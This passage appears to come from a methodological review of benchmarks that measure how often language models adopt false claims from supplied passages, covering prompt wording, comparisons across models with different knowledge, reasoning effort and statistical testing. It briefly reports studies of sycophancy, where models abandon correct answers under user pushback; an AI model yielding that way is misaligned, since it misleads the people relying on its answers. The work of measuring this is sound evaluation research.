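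Of the questions, 1,827 concern events between January 2020 and April 2024, before the knowledge cutoffs of the five models tested on them. (A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training data ends.) These are the results, with adoption given as the raw rate:

| Model | Adoption of false passages, Baseline | Adoption of false passages, Verify | Accuracy with true passages, Baseline | Accuracy with true passages, Verify |
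|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 65.8% |

The Verify prompt raised adoption of the false claim in all five models. In o4-mini, 976 answers changed to the false claim and only six changed away from it. With the Baseline prompt, o4-mini was the least deferential model, at least 46 points ahead of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. With Verify, it was about level with both, ranking fourth but only 0.2 points behind second place, and GPT-5.1 was clearly the least deferential.

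Verify also made the models worse at using true passages, mostly because they abstained. Abstentions account for 97.5% of the correct answers that GPT-5.1 lost. Both failures can occur on the same question. When asked which caucus Greene and Gosar tried to form in April 2021, o4-mini correctly answered the America First Caucus with either passage under Baseline. Under Verify, it accepted "Freedom First Caucus" from the false passage and abstained when given the true one. The same thing happened on 195 of the 877 questions it had answered correctly with both passages under Baseline.

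The first failure may occur because a fluent false passage can pass a check for relevance and consistency. The second failure is harder to explain, but some true passages may not have supported the correct answer clearly enough for a model told to be careful.

The other 1,802 questions concern events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the models' cutoffs. The models answered at most 10% of these correctly without a passage, so there were few correct answers for one to overturn. On these questions, the Verify prompt lowered adoption by 4 to 12 points in DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was tested only on this set. It made almost no difference to GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and raised o4-mini's adoption from 80.5% to 94.2%.

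The lower rates came almost entirely from abstention. Of the 247 answers that Claude switched away from the false claim, 243 became abstentions and four became correct. Its accuracy with true passages fell from 71.6% to 56.0%. A high rate of adopting false claims on these questions is weak evidence of gullibility, since a model with no answer of its own has little basis for rejecting a plausible news report.

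### Separating the check from the priority

Verify differs from Baseline in two ways, because it adds a check and gives the passage priority. To separate these, Lai and Huang tried two more prompts on the 902 most recent questions. "Passage-first" gives the passage priority without asking for a check. "Soft" asks the model to weigh the passage against its own knowledge and to prefer its knowledge if the passage seems wrong. The adoption rates were:

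| Model | Baseline (knowledge first, no check) | Soft (knowledge first, weigh both) | Passage-first (passage first, no check) | Verify (passage first, check) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 82.3% | 69.0% | 97.3% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93.6% | 92.7% | 97.0% | 92.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.1% | 94.6% | 97.0% | 92.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.7% | 92.0% | 96.7% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.1% | 94.5% | 97.5% | 95.0% |

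Giving the passage priority raised adoption in every model, and asking for a check then lowered it. In Llama 4 Maverick, priority added 6.0 points and the check removed 17.5, so adoption was lower under Verify than under Baseline. In o4-mini, priority added 15.1 points and the check removed only 1.8, so adoption remained above Baseline.

When the passage is insufficient, the model is instructed to fall back on its own knowledge under Passage-first but to abstain under Verify. Some of the reduction credited to the check may therefore come from this difference. The comparison also covers only events that the models mostly had no knowledge of. Passage priority is the most likely reason for the large increases on older events, but Lai and Huang did not run Passage-first on those.

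### Warning the model about the passage

Another prompt in FutureBench warns that the passage may be "deliberately misleading" and tells the model to trust its own knowledge when the two conflict. The next table gives conditioned adoption rates on the older events, with the Verify column calculated from the published changes:

| Model | Baseline | Verify | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 21.9% | 82.3% | 13.8% |
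| GPT-5.1 | 33.1% | 70.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.2% | 79.6% | 29.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0% | 82.3% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.1% | 89.0% | 53.5% |

The prompt still has an effect when only baseline-correct items are counted. On these items, o4-mini is 11 points less deferential than GPT-5.1 with the Baseline prompt, 12 points more deferential with the Verify prompt, and about as deferential when both get the warning.

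Lai and Huang also looked at the questions on which a model switched from the correct answer under Baseline to the false one under Verify. The warning restored the correct answer on 546 of 552 such questions for GPT-5.1, 611 of 707 for o4-mini, and between 82.5% and 98.9% across the five models. These figures somewhat overstate the warning's effect, because the models had answered all these questions correctly under Baseline. The fairer comparison is with Baseline on all the baseline-correct items, where the warning lowered adoption of the false answer by 8 to 33 points.

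The warning changed each model's accuracy with true passages by less than one point. The share of questions a model couldn't answer unaided ranged from 22% to 59%, so this is reasonable evidence that the models kept using true passages. The result for newer events is less favorable and comes from o4-mini alone. There, the warning lowered adoption from 82.3% to 75.2% and accuracy with true passages by 2.5 points.

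### An instruction to use only applicable context

In *MISLEADQA*, telling models to use only passages that apply to the question halved how often they adopted true passages about another case, mainly because abstention rose from 12.2% to 77.9%. Wang and colleagues also told the models not to correct the evidence from outside knowledge, and to abstain if applicable passages contradicted each other.

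The same instruction has an odd consequence when the passage is false. A false passage about Nebraska's 1997 minimum wage does apply to a question about Nebraska in 1997, so an obedient model has to give the wrong figure. The results for individual models show why this matters:

| Model | Adopted false passage, standard prompt | Adopted false passage, with instruction | Abstained on true passage about another case, with instruction |
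|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.9% | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 85.4% | 87.7% | 78.3% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 76.7% | 77.5% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.8% | 65.6% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 70.9% | 48.9% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 63.7% | 43.3% | 86.9% |

Gemma looks like the most deferential model when given the instruction, with an adoption rate of 93.5%. But it also abstained, as instructed, on 92.5% of items where the passage was about another case and 99.4% of items where a true and a false passage contradicted each other, so its adoption rate probably also reflects instruction-following. This explanation fits OLMo's 77.5% rate less well, because OLMo mostly failed to abstain when instructed to, and its adoption rate hardly changed when the instruction was added.

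The two smaller Qwen3 models adopted the false answer much less often with the instruction, but this doesn't show that they kept more correct answers. Averaged over the six models, the share of correct answers with a false passage fell from 17.9% to 13.9%, while abstentions and distractors became more common. With a true passage alone, the instruction also lowered accuracy, from 98.7% to 91.3%. The instruction changed several rules at once, so the results don't show which part of the wording caused these effects.

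### Rewording without changing the task

Researchers can also reword a prompt without changing which source should take priority, for example by writing "choose the correct option" instead of "answer the question". This should not change a model's answers, but it sometimes does.

Estimates of how much prompt wording matters vary widely. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing their meaning. The worst paraphrase lowered average accuracy by at most 1.2 points for seven of the eight models and by 5.7 points for GPT-5. Typos and spacing errors lowered it more, by 6.5 to 9.4 points depending on the model. A single alteration of any kind changed the models' ranking in 63% of cases.

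*The Wording Effect* (2026) reports a much larger figure. Across eight models, accuracy on the same problems spanned an average of 74.7 points when the problems were phrased in different valid ways. The span between the best and worst results tends to grow with the number of phrasings, so the two studies' figures are not directly comparable.

Part of the apparent sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 prompt templates that varied the wording, option labels and way of requesting an answer. When they scored Gemma 2 by the probabilities of the answer options on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%. When a language model judged its written answers instead, the standard deviation of its accuracy across templates fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5. The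 average correlation between rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means identical rankings.

Wording still mattered on harder questions. On the difficult science questions in GPQA Diamond, the ranking correlation rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Human annotators marked Gemma 2's answers to 50 questions from each set under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same under every template for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions but only 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions. Models used as judges can also be sensitive to wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared paraphrased prompts for judging four models' answers and found that the models' positions in one task changed in 43.3% of comparisons.

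The argument about scoring doesn't explain the FutureBench results, because a language model judged those answers too and o4-mini's adoption rate still rose by 53 points. Hua and colleagues varied how the prompt asked for an answer, whereas Lai and Huang also changed which source the model should trust.

### One prompt or several

The simplest approach is to use one neutral prompt for every model, as Wang and colleagues do in their main experiment. This takes little effort and keeps differences in instructions from being mistaken for differences between documents. But if the prompt gives no instructions about the passage, each model follows its own default behavior, and one model may treat any supplied text as material it is supposed to use. The score then measures that default behavior under one particular wording.

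The alternative is to test several prompts and report the spread of scores. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark, runs several prompts per task and reports the minimum, maximum and average scores. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) recommends reporting a model's average accuracy across paraphrases, the share of questions it answers correctly under every paraphrase, and the share it answers correctly under at least one.

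The same three figures would be useful for deference. Suppose a model adopts the false answer under every wording on 20 of 100 baseline-correct items, under half the wordings on 30, and never on the other 50. Its adoption rate is 35% averaged across wordings, with 20% of items adopted under every wording and 50% under at least one. A second model that adopts the false answer on the same 35 items under every wording has the same average, but rewording the prompt would never change its answers.

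Testing with several prompts is most useful when models have similar scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with three prompts. A typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 between prompts, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Some models moved up to seven places in the ranking, but the top and bottom groups remained separate.

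Researchers also need to repeat each prompt, because some answers change between identical runs. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measures this variation separately from the variation between versions of a prompt. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once and acknowledge that their estimate of prompt sensitivity may include random changes.

Averaging results across prompts makes sense only if the prompts set the same task. On the older FutureBench events, average deference across the Baseline and Verify prompts is 60.5% for o4-mini and 58.8% for GPT-5.1. These averages are almost equal, although o4-mini is 9 points less deferential than GPT-5.1 with one prompt and 12 points more deferential with the other.

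A better design would use several wordings of each instruction and report the results for each instruction separately. Lai and Huang did this on a small scale by giving o4-mini three differently worded prompts that asked for a check. The adoption rates were 89.5%, 93.0% and 95.6%, all above the Baseline rate of 82.3%, so the increase doesn't depend on one choice of words.

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends labeling every test case with the source that should prevail. Researchers could then report separately how often a model switches when it should and when it shouldn't. For the planet item, the right answer would be Saturn for every version of the "according to the passage" prompt and Jupiter for every version of the other two prompts.

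## Comparing models that know different things

A conditioned adoption rate counts only the questions that a model answered correctly without the document. No two models know exactly the same things, so comparing their rates means comparing results on different sets of questions.

Suppose a small model can answer 60 of 100 questions, and a larger one can answer the same 60 plus 20 more obscure ones. On the 60 questions that both know, each model switches to the false document's answer 12 times. The larger model also switches on 16 of its 20 extra questions:

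```
small model:   12 / 60         = 20%
large model:  (12 + 16) / 80   = 35%
```

The larger model looks much more deferential, although the two did equally well on the questions both could answer. The small model already got the obscure questions wrong, so false context could not change its answers there from right to wrong.

*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes the same problem in a test of social bias. The usual score is the share of stereotyped answers among the questions a model answers. Because further training changed which questions the model answered, the score could move even if the model's preferences stayed the same, and careful reporting can't fix this.

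### Three sizes of Qwen3

Wang and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3 on *MISLEADQA*, each on its own baseline-correct items:

| Model | Baseline-correct items (of 959) | Adopted false passage | Adopted true passage about another case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 388 | 63.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 454 | 70.9% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 512 | 85.4% | 24.6% |

The largest Qwen3 model adopts false passages 22 points more often than the smallest. Each model's questions are a different mix of the dataset's five groups, and models are much easier to mislead on some groups than on others. Applying the six-model average rate for each group to each Qwen3 model's mix gives expected rates of 74.3%, 74.8% and 76.4%, so the mix explains only about 2 of the 22 points.

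Within each group, the questions that only the larger model knows may still be the ones it knows least securely. Whether that could explain the rest of the difference depends on how many items the models share. The 32B model avoided the target on 75 of its 512 items, and the 8B model on 141 of its 388. If the 32B model also knew at least 323 (83%) of the 8B model's items, at least 76 of those 141 would be shared, so the 32B model would have been more deferential on the same questions. An overlap that large is plausible for two models of one family, but the published tables give only the size of each set.

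Even a rise with model size on shared questions would not show that size was the cause. The increase from 8B to 14B is 7 points, with a margin of error of about 6 if the items are independent. The increase from 14B to 32B is twice as large, but the 32B model was compressed to 4 bits per parameter and ran in different software. Adoption of true passages about another case doesn't rise steadily with size. The results do show that knowing more of the answers didn't make these models better at keeping them.

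### Choosing the questions to compare

Researchers have four main ways to choose the questions for a comparison:

| Questions compared | What the method keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's own baseline-correct items | Every correct answer a model could lose | A common test |
| Items that all the models know | Identical questions for every model | Everything the weakest model doesn't know |
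| Groups of similar difficulty | Easy and hard items, scored separately | Precision, because some groups are small |
| Items with equal baseline confidence | Answers that are equally secure | Models that don't reveal option probabilities |

The simplest remedy is to compare models only on the items they all answer correctly, but a single weak model can remove most of the data. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Mistral-Small-4 answered only one question correctly in ClockQA, one of the four datasets. That left the five models with one ClockQA item in common, so the researchers dropped the dataset from the shared comparison. Adding another weak model would shrink the set again and change every score. The surviving questions also tend to be easy, so the results provide little evidence about obscure facts, where a false document can do the most damage. Comparing the models two at a time, on the items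 each pair shares, keeps more of the data.

Sorting questions by difficulty avoids discarding the hard ones. Ravikiran and Vohra graded English questions this way. Conditioned adoption was 6.6% on the easy questions, which the other three models all got right, and 27.8% on the hard ones, which none of them got right.

These figures show how far the mix of questions alone can move a score. Suppose two models both have exactly these rates, but hard questions make up 10% of one model's baseline-correct items and 30% of the other's (and none are of medium difficulty):

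```
10% hard:  0.9 x 6.6 + 0.1 x 27.8 =  8.7%
30% hard:  0.7 x 6.6 + 0.3 x 27.8 = 13.0%
```

Averaging the easy and hard rates with the same weights for both models would remove the 4-point gap. That gap is about as large as the one between GPT-5.4 (10.1%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (14.2%) in the same study.

Grouping questions by difficulty can also help rule out difficulty as the explanation for a gap. Adoption was higher in the Indian languages than in English within both groups, by 9.5 points on easy questions and 17.1 points on hard ones. Without this grouping, difficulty might have explained why the four models deferred more in the Indian languages, because they answered only 48% of those questions correctly at baseline, compared with 62% of the English ones.

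The grading is coarse, though. Even with all four models pooled, the interval for hard English questions is about as wide as 40 independent answers would give, which is too little data to compare the models with each other. Difficulty is also hard to measure with a single prompt. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested models with 32 prompt configurations and found that question difficulty measured under just one of them had a reliability of at most 0.65, where 1 is perfect.

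Matching on confidence deals most directly with insecure answers, including lucky guesses. For each known item, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) measures the lead, which is how far the model's own answer is ahead of the suggested one beforehand, and the push, which is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The answer changes if the push is at least as large as the lead, so the same push can change one model's answer but not that of a model with a larger lead.

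The paper sorts each model version's known items into five equal groups by lead and reports the push and the share of changed answers for each group. This works well for comparing the effects of different suggestions on one model. Comparing models would require the same numerical cut-offs for all of them, because the items in one model's highest group may have smaller leads than those in another's lowest group.

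A model's confidence only partly explains how readily it defers. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested eleven frontier models and found that a user's pushback had several times more effect on items where a model was close to undecided. Yet in the most affected models, about half of the total effect came from items they had answered with certainty.

Someone choosing a single model may care most about the rate on that model's own items, since it shows what share of its correct answers are at risk. Claiming that one model is more deferential than another requires shared or matched items. Researchers can calculate both rates from the same stored answers.

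### Whether abler models defer less

Early evidence suggested that larger models defer less to false context. In *Too Big to Fool* (December 2024), Samsami, Richter and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger model from each of four families: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Phi-3 and Mistral. They added a false hint, such as "(hint: the correct answer is A)", to questions from a range of multiple-choice benchmarks. In every family, the larger model lost a smaller share of its accuracy.

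The larger models were not simply ignoring the prompt. With true hints, all eight models scored almost perfectly. When the researchers told them to give a wrong answer on purpose, the larger model usually did so more often, except in the Gemma family.

Samsami and colleagues divided each fall in accuracy by the original accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 75% counts as 6.25% and a fall from 60% to 55% as 8.33%. This adjusts for a model's original accuracy but not for how secure its answers were. Smaller models probably had more lucky guesses among their correct answers, which would make them look easier to mislead. The study also tested only two sizes per family, so it can't show whether the trend is steady.

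Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, avoided the problem of different item sets by testing every model on the same questions. They put a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is Munich" before a question and measured how much it raised the model's raw score for "Munich". Across seven Cerebras-GPT models, the average increase shrank from 9.69 in the smallest (111 million parameters) to 2.30 in the largest (13 billion). The scores are logarithmic, so compared with a word whose score did not change, an increase of 2.30 multiplies the odds of the false answer by about 10, and an increase of 9.69 multiplies them by about 16,000.

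The trend roughly follows a power law:

```
rise in score = a x (number of parameters)^(-0.33)
```

Each doubling in model size therefore cuts the effect of a false statement by about 20%. But when the added text was a single random word that meant nothing in context, its effect grew with model size, from 0.82 to 1.97. Both trends also appeared in the Pythia models. All of these models are older and small by current standards, and none had chat training.

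Newer models don't follow a simple rule. These are results from MedMisBench, including the condition that showed the true sentence alongside all the false ones:

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Correct answers lost to one false sentence | Lost with all the sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 83.5% | 65.0% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 81.3% | 36.1% | 4.2% |
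| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium reasoning | 75.6% | 39.9% | 6.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 68.6% | 59.4% | 31.7% |
| MedGemma 27B | 49.7% | 65.1% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 47.0% | 65.1% | 41.1% |

Gemini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.4 without added text but lost far more of its correct answers when shown a single false sentence. Differences in which questions the models first answered correctly can't explain this gap. Given their accuracies, both models must have answered at least 64.8% of the questions correctly. Gemini lost its correct answer on 54.3% of all questions (65.0% of 83.5%), and GPT-5.4 on 29.3%. Even with the minimum overlap, if Gemini lost every question that only it had answered correctly and GPT-5.4 lost none of its own, Gemini would have lost about 55% of the shared questions and GPT-5.4 about 45%. Any other arrangement makes the gap wider.

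Accuracy and the loss from one false sentence have a weak negative correlation (about -0.4) across all 11 configurations in the benchmark, but a positive one (about 0.7) among the eight commercial configurations. Neither figure is reliable, because the eight commercial configurations are only four models with two reasoning settings each. The last column of the table fits much better with the idea that ability helps. The stronger models were good at picking out the true sentence when they could compare it with false ones, although some often accepted a false sentence on its own.

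Greater ability can even make it easier for a model to follow a misleading pattern. In *When Context Misleads: In-context Learning with Jurisdiction in Large Language Models* (not the similarly titled paper by Jin and colleagues), Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models several worked examples that all followed the same false rule in a subject such as physics or history, then asked a question to which the real rule gave a different answer. Among the answers that matched either rule, the share that followed the real one fell from 27.6% for Qwen3 0.6B to 24.1% for Qwen3 14B, while accuracy on a general test of learning from examples rose from 44.9% to 72.3%.

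Leading models varied widely. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the real rule 55.1% of the time, while Gemini 3.5 Flash followed it only 13.6% of the time, less often than the smallest Qwen3 model did. A small model may resist a false rule partly because it can't work out the rule. The prompts included hints that the false rule was, for example, someone's personal theory, but no statement that it was false, so a model could also reasonably have treated the task as continuing the pattern. In the Qwen3 models, removing the examples raised the share of real-rule answers by an average of 30 percentage points, while removing the statement of the false rule raised it by only 8. The study is therefore more informative about examples than about false documents.

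### Reasoning effort

Zhou and colleagues ran each of the four commercial models at two levels of reasoning effort:

| Model | Change in effort | Accuracy without added text | Correct answers lost to one false sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None to medium | 74.9% to 81.3% | 39.6% to 36.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low to medium | 70.3% to 75.6% | 42.6% to 39.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low to high | 83.1% to 83.5% | 61.7% to 65.0% |
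| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Minimal to medium | 71.0% to 77.6% | 37.5% to 54.0% |

More reasoning raised accuracy in all four models, but it made the two Gemini models easier to mislead. Reasoning also changes which questions a model gets right, so comparing the same model at two reasoning levels still means comparing different sets of questions. This probably doesn't explain the result for Flash-Lite. Even if reasoning only added correct answers and the false sentence made the model lose all of them, the model would still have lost about 50% of the questions it answered correctly at minimal effort, up from 37.5% without the extra reasoning. The changes in the other three models are small enough that the difference in questions could matter.

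Two more studies found no general protection. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models took a graduate economics exam with and without a red herring. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points whether the models reasoned by default, could reason but did not, or had no reasoning mode. The paper calls this similarity a null result and doesn't claim that the three types are equal. The models that reasoned by default were more accurate (66.5%, against 44.3% for those with no reasoning mode), so a similar fall in points meant losing a smaller share of their correct answers.

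*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) compared four models with thinking on and off. Sources with impossible statistics influenced the models almost as much as sources with valid ones, and thinking didn't help them tell the two apart. Thinking did make some models respond more strongly to a source's presentation and others less strongly, so a benchmark should treat each thinking setting as a separate model.

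### The model that wrote the false text

Gemini-3-flash wrote the false sentences in MedMisBench, so Gemini 3.1 Pro may have lost so many answers because the sentences resembled its own writing. The benchmark's check with sentences rewritten by GPT-5.4 is evidence against this, because Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss barely changed (63.8% to 63.0%). The gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 narrowed from 29 points to 22, but their order stayed the same.

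Zhou and colleagues did not include GPT-5.4 among the models they retested, so the check can't show whether GPT-5.4 is more easily misled by its own sentences. A full test would give both models both sets of sentences:

```
                       Gemini's text      GPT-5.4's text
Gemini 3.1 Pro               a                  b
GPT-5.4                      c                  d

own-text effect = (a - b) - (c - d)
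```

If one set is more persuasive, it raises both models' losses and the two differences cancel. A positive result would mean the models are, on balance, more susceptible to text from their own family. It is simpler to use a generator from a company whose models are not in the test.

The check also shows how much results vary between runs. The questions without added text were the same each time, and Zhou and colleagues set the temperature to zero in the main evaluation. Yet accuracy on these questions in the two sets of results was 86.0% and 84.2% for Gemini, 73.3% and 74.3% for Claude, and 45.2% and 46.3% for Qwen3.6-27B. The regenerated sentences can't have caused these changes, so differences of a point or two between models mean little.

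### Knowledge cutoffs and earlier exposure

A model trained on more recent text will usually know more about recent events, which changes both its baseline-correct items and how often it adopts false claims. On FutureBench with the Baseline prompt, GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer on 42.7% of questions about events before its cutoff and 92.0% of questions about later events. For DeepSeek-V3, the rates were 79.9% and 93.4%. If only one of two models could have learned about the events in a benchmark, most of the difference in their raw adoption rates might come from their training dates.

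Choosing events that precede every model's cutoff helps, but the models still differ in what they know. Of 1,825 questions about such events, DeepSeek-V3 answered 749 correctly without a passage and GPT-5.1 answered 1,422. Lai and Huang recommend keeping one fixed set of questions to compare models over time, adding new sets as events occur, and reporting the sets separately. A combined average could change simply because the questions had changed. Each model also needs a new test without passages, because events after one model's cutoff may precede its successor's.

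Models may also have seen the benchmark's questions in training. Zhou and colleagues took their questions from public datasets, and they emphasize lost answers over accuracy partly for this reason. Counting only the questions a model answers correctly at baseline doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model that has seen a question with its answer many times may be less likely to change that answer, and so look more resistant than it would on unfamiliar facts.

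To check for memorization, Samsami and colleagues removed the question to see whether a model could pick the right option from the choices alone. They also compared a model trained heavily on the test data with one that had never seen it. They concluded that memorization probably did not explain the larger models' resistance to false context.

Publishing the false documents creates another risk because later models could train on them. A model could learn to reject those particular claims if the labels are attached, or learn them as facts if the labels are missing. Lai and Huang warn that readers could mistake their news-style passages for real reporting, and they plan to release each passage with a label and the correct answer.

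### Hosted models that change

Companies can update a model without changing its name, so two researchers who test the same product may be testing different systems. Some commercial models scored lower on MedMisBench's original questions than in earlier published reports, and Zhou and colleagues could not check whether the versions or settings matched. Lai and Huang did not keep fixed versions or exact access dates for their original runs, and acknowledge that updates may have affected results on the prompts they tested later. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unavailable by the time they ran the older questions, so they have results for it only on the newer ones.

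If a provider updates a model between the no-context test and the document test, the update could change some answers regardless of the document, and the benchmark would count some of those changes as deference. Researchers can reduce this risk by running both tests close together and repeating some baseline questions at the end. Ravikiran and Vohra accessed all their models on a single recorded date, although they note that a hosted model's output can vary even at temperature zero.

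Open-weight models give researchers more control. Wang and colleagues fixed the exact version of each model and its software, then repeated the no-context test. All 5,754 answers matched the first run.

Every model should also be tested on the same prompts. *Measured or Real?* warns that if some models are never tested on a particular prompt configuration, the comparison has a bias that adding questions cannot remove. When the paper compared models with themselves, giving each copy a different set of configurations, one copy sometimes appeared to outperform the other.

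### How large a difference must be

Suppose a model adopts the false answer on 30% of 200 baseline-correct items. If the items are independent, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points:

```
1.96 x sqrt(0.30 x 0.70 / 200) = 0.064
```

If a second model has a similar score on 200 different items, the difference between them has a margin of about 9 points:

```
1.96 x sqrt(2 x 0.30 x 0.70 / 200) = 0.090
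```

Two models that score 30% and 36% might therefore not really differ. Reducing the margin of error on the difference to 5 points would take about 650 items per model.

A paired test gets more from the same number of questions, provided that both models answer the same ones. Suppose two models share 200 baseline-correct items, with these results:

| | Second model adopts | Second model does not |
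|---|---|---|
| First model adopts | 40 | 20 |
| First model does not | 8 | 132 |

The first model adopts the false context on 60 items (30%) and the second on 48 (24%). The 172 items on which they behaved alike don't show which is more deferential, so McNemar's test uses only the other 28, which split 20 to 8. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 3.6% of the time. The margin of error on the 6-point difference is about 5 points, compared with almost 9 if each model had been tested on different items. Lai and Huang use this test to compare prompts, and it works equally well for models.

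Averaging repeated answers to each question improves precision further by reducing the noise from randomness in the models' replies. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), combining averaging with pairing can reveal differences several times smaller than unpaired comparisons can.

All these margins assume that each question provides separate evidence. Questions about the same state's minimum wage, five paraphrases of one question, or five items built on one false rule do not. If each group of related questions has m members and their results have a correlation of c, the effective number of questions is:

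```
effective number = actual number / (1 + (m - 1) x c)
```

If a benchmark has 200 questions in groups of five, and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is 91. The margin of error on a rate of 30% then grows from 6 percentage points to more than 9.

The standard remedy is to resample whole groups. Wang and colleagues sorted their 959 items into 489 groups and drew groups at random, with replacement, 10,000 times. They recalculated every result for each draw and used the same draws for all models. The interval for the gap between false passages and true passages about another case ran from 42 to 50 points. When they merged groups that shared documents or distractor sources, leaving 132, the interval became more than three times as wide, running from 30 to 57 points, but the gap was still clear. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift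 in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. The paper also compares two samples from the same model, where any apparent difference must be noise.

Comparing many models also makes false positives more likely. As *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes, K models produce K(K - 1)/2 pairs, so the 11 configurations in MedMisBench would produce 55. If all 11 were equally deferential, about three pairs would still differ significantly at the usual 5% level by chance.

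The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method is less strict: it compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by 55, the next with 5% divided by 54, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false findings among the differences that researchers report. *evalci* (2026), a software library, applies either Holm's method or Benjamini-Hochberg to every pair, so researchers can't correct for only the comparisons they chose to report. The paired result above, with a p-value of 3.6%, would pass as a single planned test but fail Holm's correction if it were the smallest of three p-values.

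Choosing the main comparisons in advance reduces the correction needed for multiple comparisons. Wang and colleagues named two and used 97.5% intervals for both. Researchers rarely do this when they rank many models, and *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that many neighboring models on two public leaderboards were too close for the benchmark to separate.

### A reporting checklist

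A comparison of models should include:

- the number of baseline-correct items for each model, and how many each pair shares
- adoption rates on each model's own items and on the shared items, with difficulty or confidence groups if they are large enough
- separate rates for correct answers lost and wrong answers corrected, since *Are You Sure You're Sure?* shows that a pooled rate can change with the mix of questions alone
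- each model's exact version, reasoning setting, numerical precision and access date
- the model that wrote the false text, and whether any tested model is related to it
- the dates of the facts, the models' knowledge cutoffs, and when the questions and false documents became public
- paired differences, with intervals that resample groups of related questions
- the number of comparisons made, which of them the researchers planned, and the correction they used

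## Whether multiple-choice results carry over to other settings

False-context benchmarks compare models by the option letters they choose, but people more often ask a language model to explain something, summarize a file or help with a decision. Whether a model picks the target option in a test might not predict whether it repeats the false claim in its own words, for example in a summary.

### What a single letter leaves out

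Suppose a model has read the false passage about Saturn and can reply however it likes. The benchmark would have to reduce each of these replies to a letter:

| Written reply | Closest letter |
|---|---|
| Saturn. | B |
| The passage gives Saturn, though I would have said Jupiter. | B or C |
| Jupiter. The passage's figure for Saturn looks too short. | C |
| Where does the 9.1-hour figure come from? | None |

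A model that must pick one of the listed answers can't hedge as in the second reply, report a conflict as in the third or ask for evidence as in the fourth. Adding an abstention option only partly solves this, because a user who sees "Insufficient information" still doesn't know which claim to check.

The multiple-choice format can make a hedging model look deferential, but it can also make a model look more resistant to false context than it would be when writing a free-form answer. The options always include the correct answer, which may help the model recall something it would not have recalled unaided, whereas an open prompt may contain only the false answer.

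### The same questions in both formats

Models answer considerably better when given a list of options, even when nobody is trying to mislead them. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots with web search about stories that BBC News had just published. For one day's questions, they collected 850 pairs of answers, one multiple-choice and one written. The chatbots got 86.9% right with five options and 70% to 71% without them, depending on which of three language models graded the written answers. Individual chatbots lost 11 to 22 points without the options, but their ranking stayed the same.

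The ranking did change when Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RuozhiBench*, tested models on 677 trick questions from a Chinese forum, such as whether you could overturn a moving car by tripping it with your leg. In the open version, three language models graded each written answer. In the two-choice version, the model had to pick the better of two answers that models had written earlier. These are the scores of four leading models, with their ranks among the 16 in the published results:

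| Model | Written answers | Two choices |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 62.0 (1st) | 40.8 (9th) |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 59.0 (2nd) | 46.5 (5th) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.8 (3rd) | 56.9 (1st) |
| GPT-4o | 54.4 (6th) | 53.1 (2nd) |

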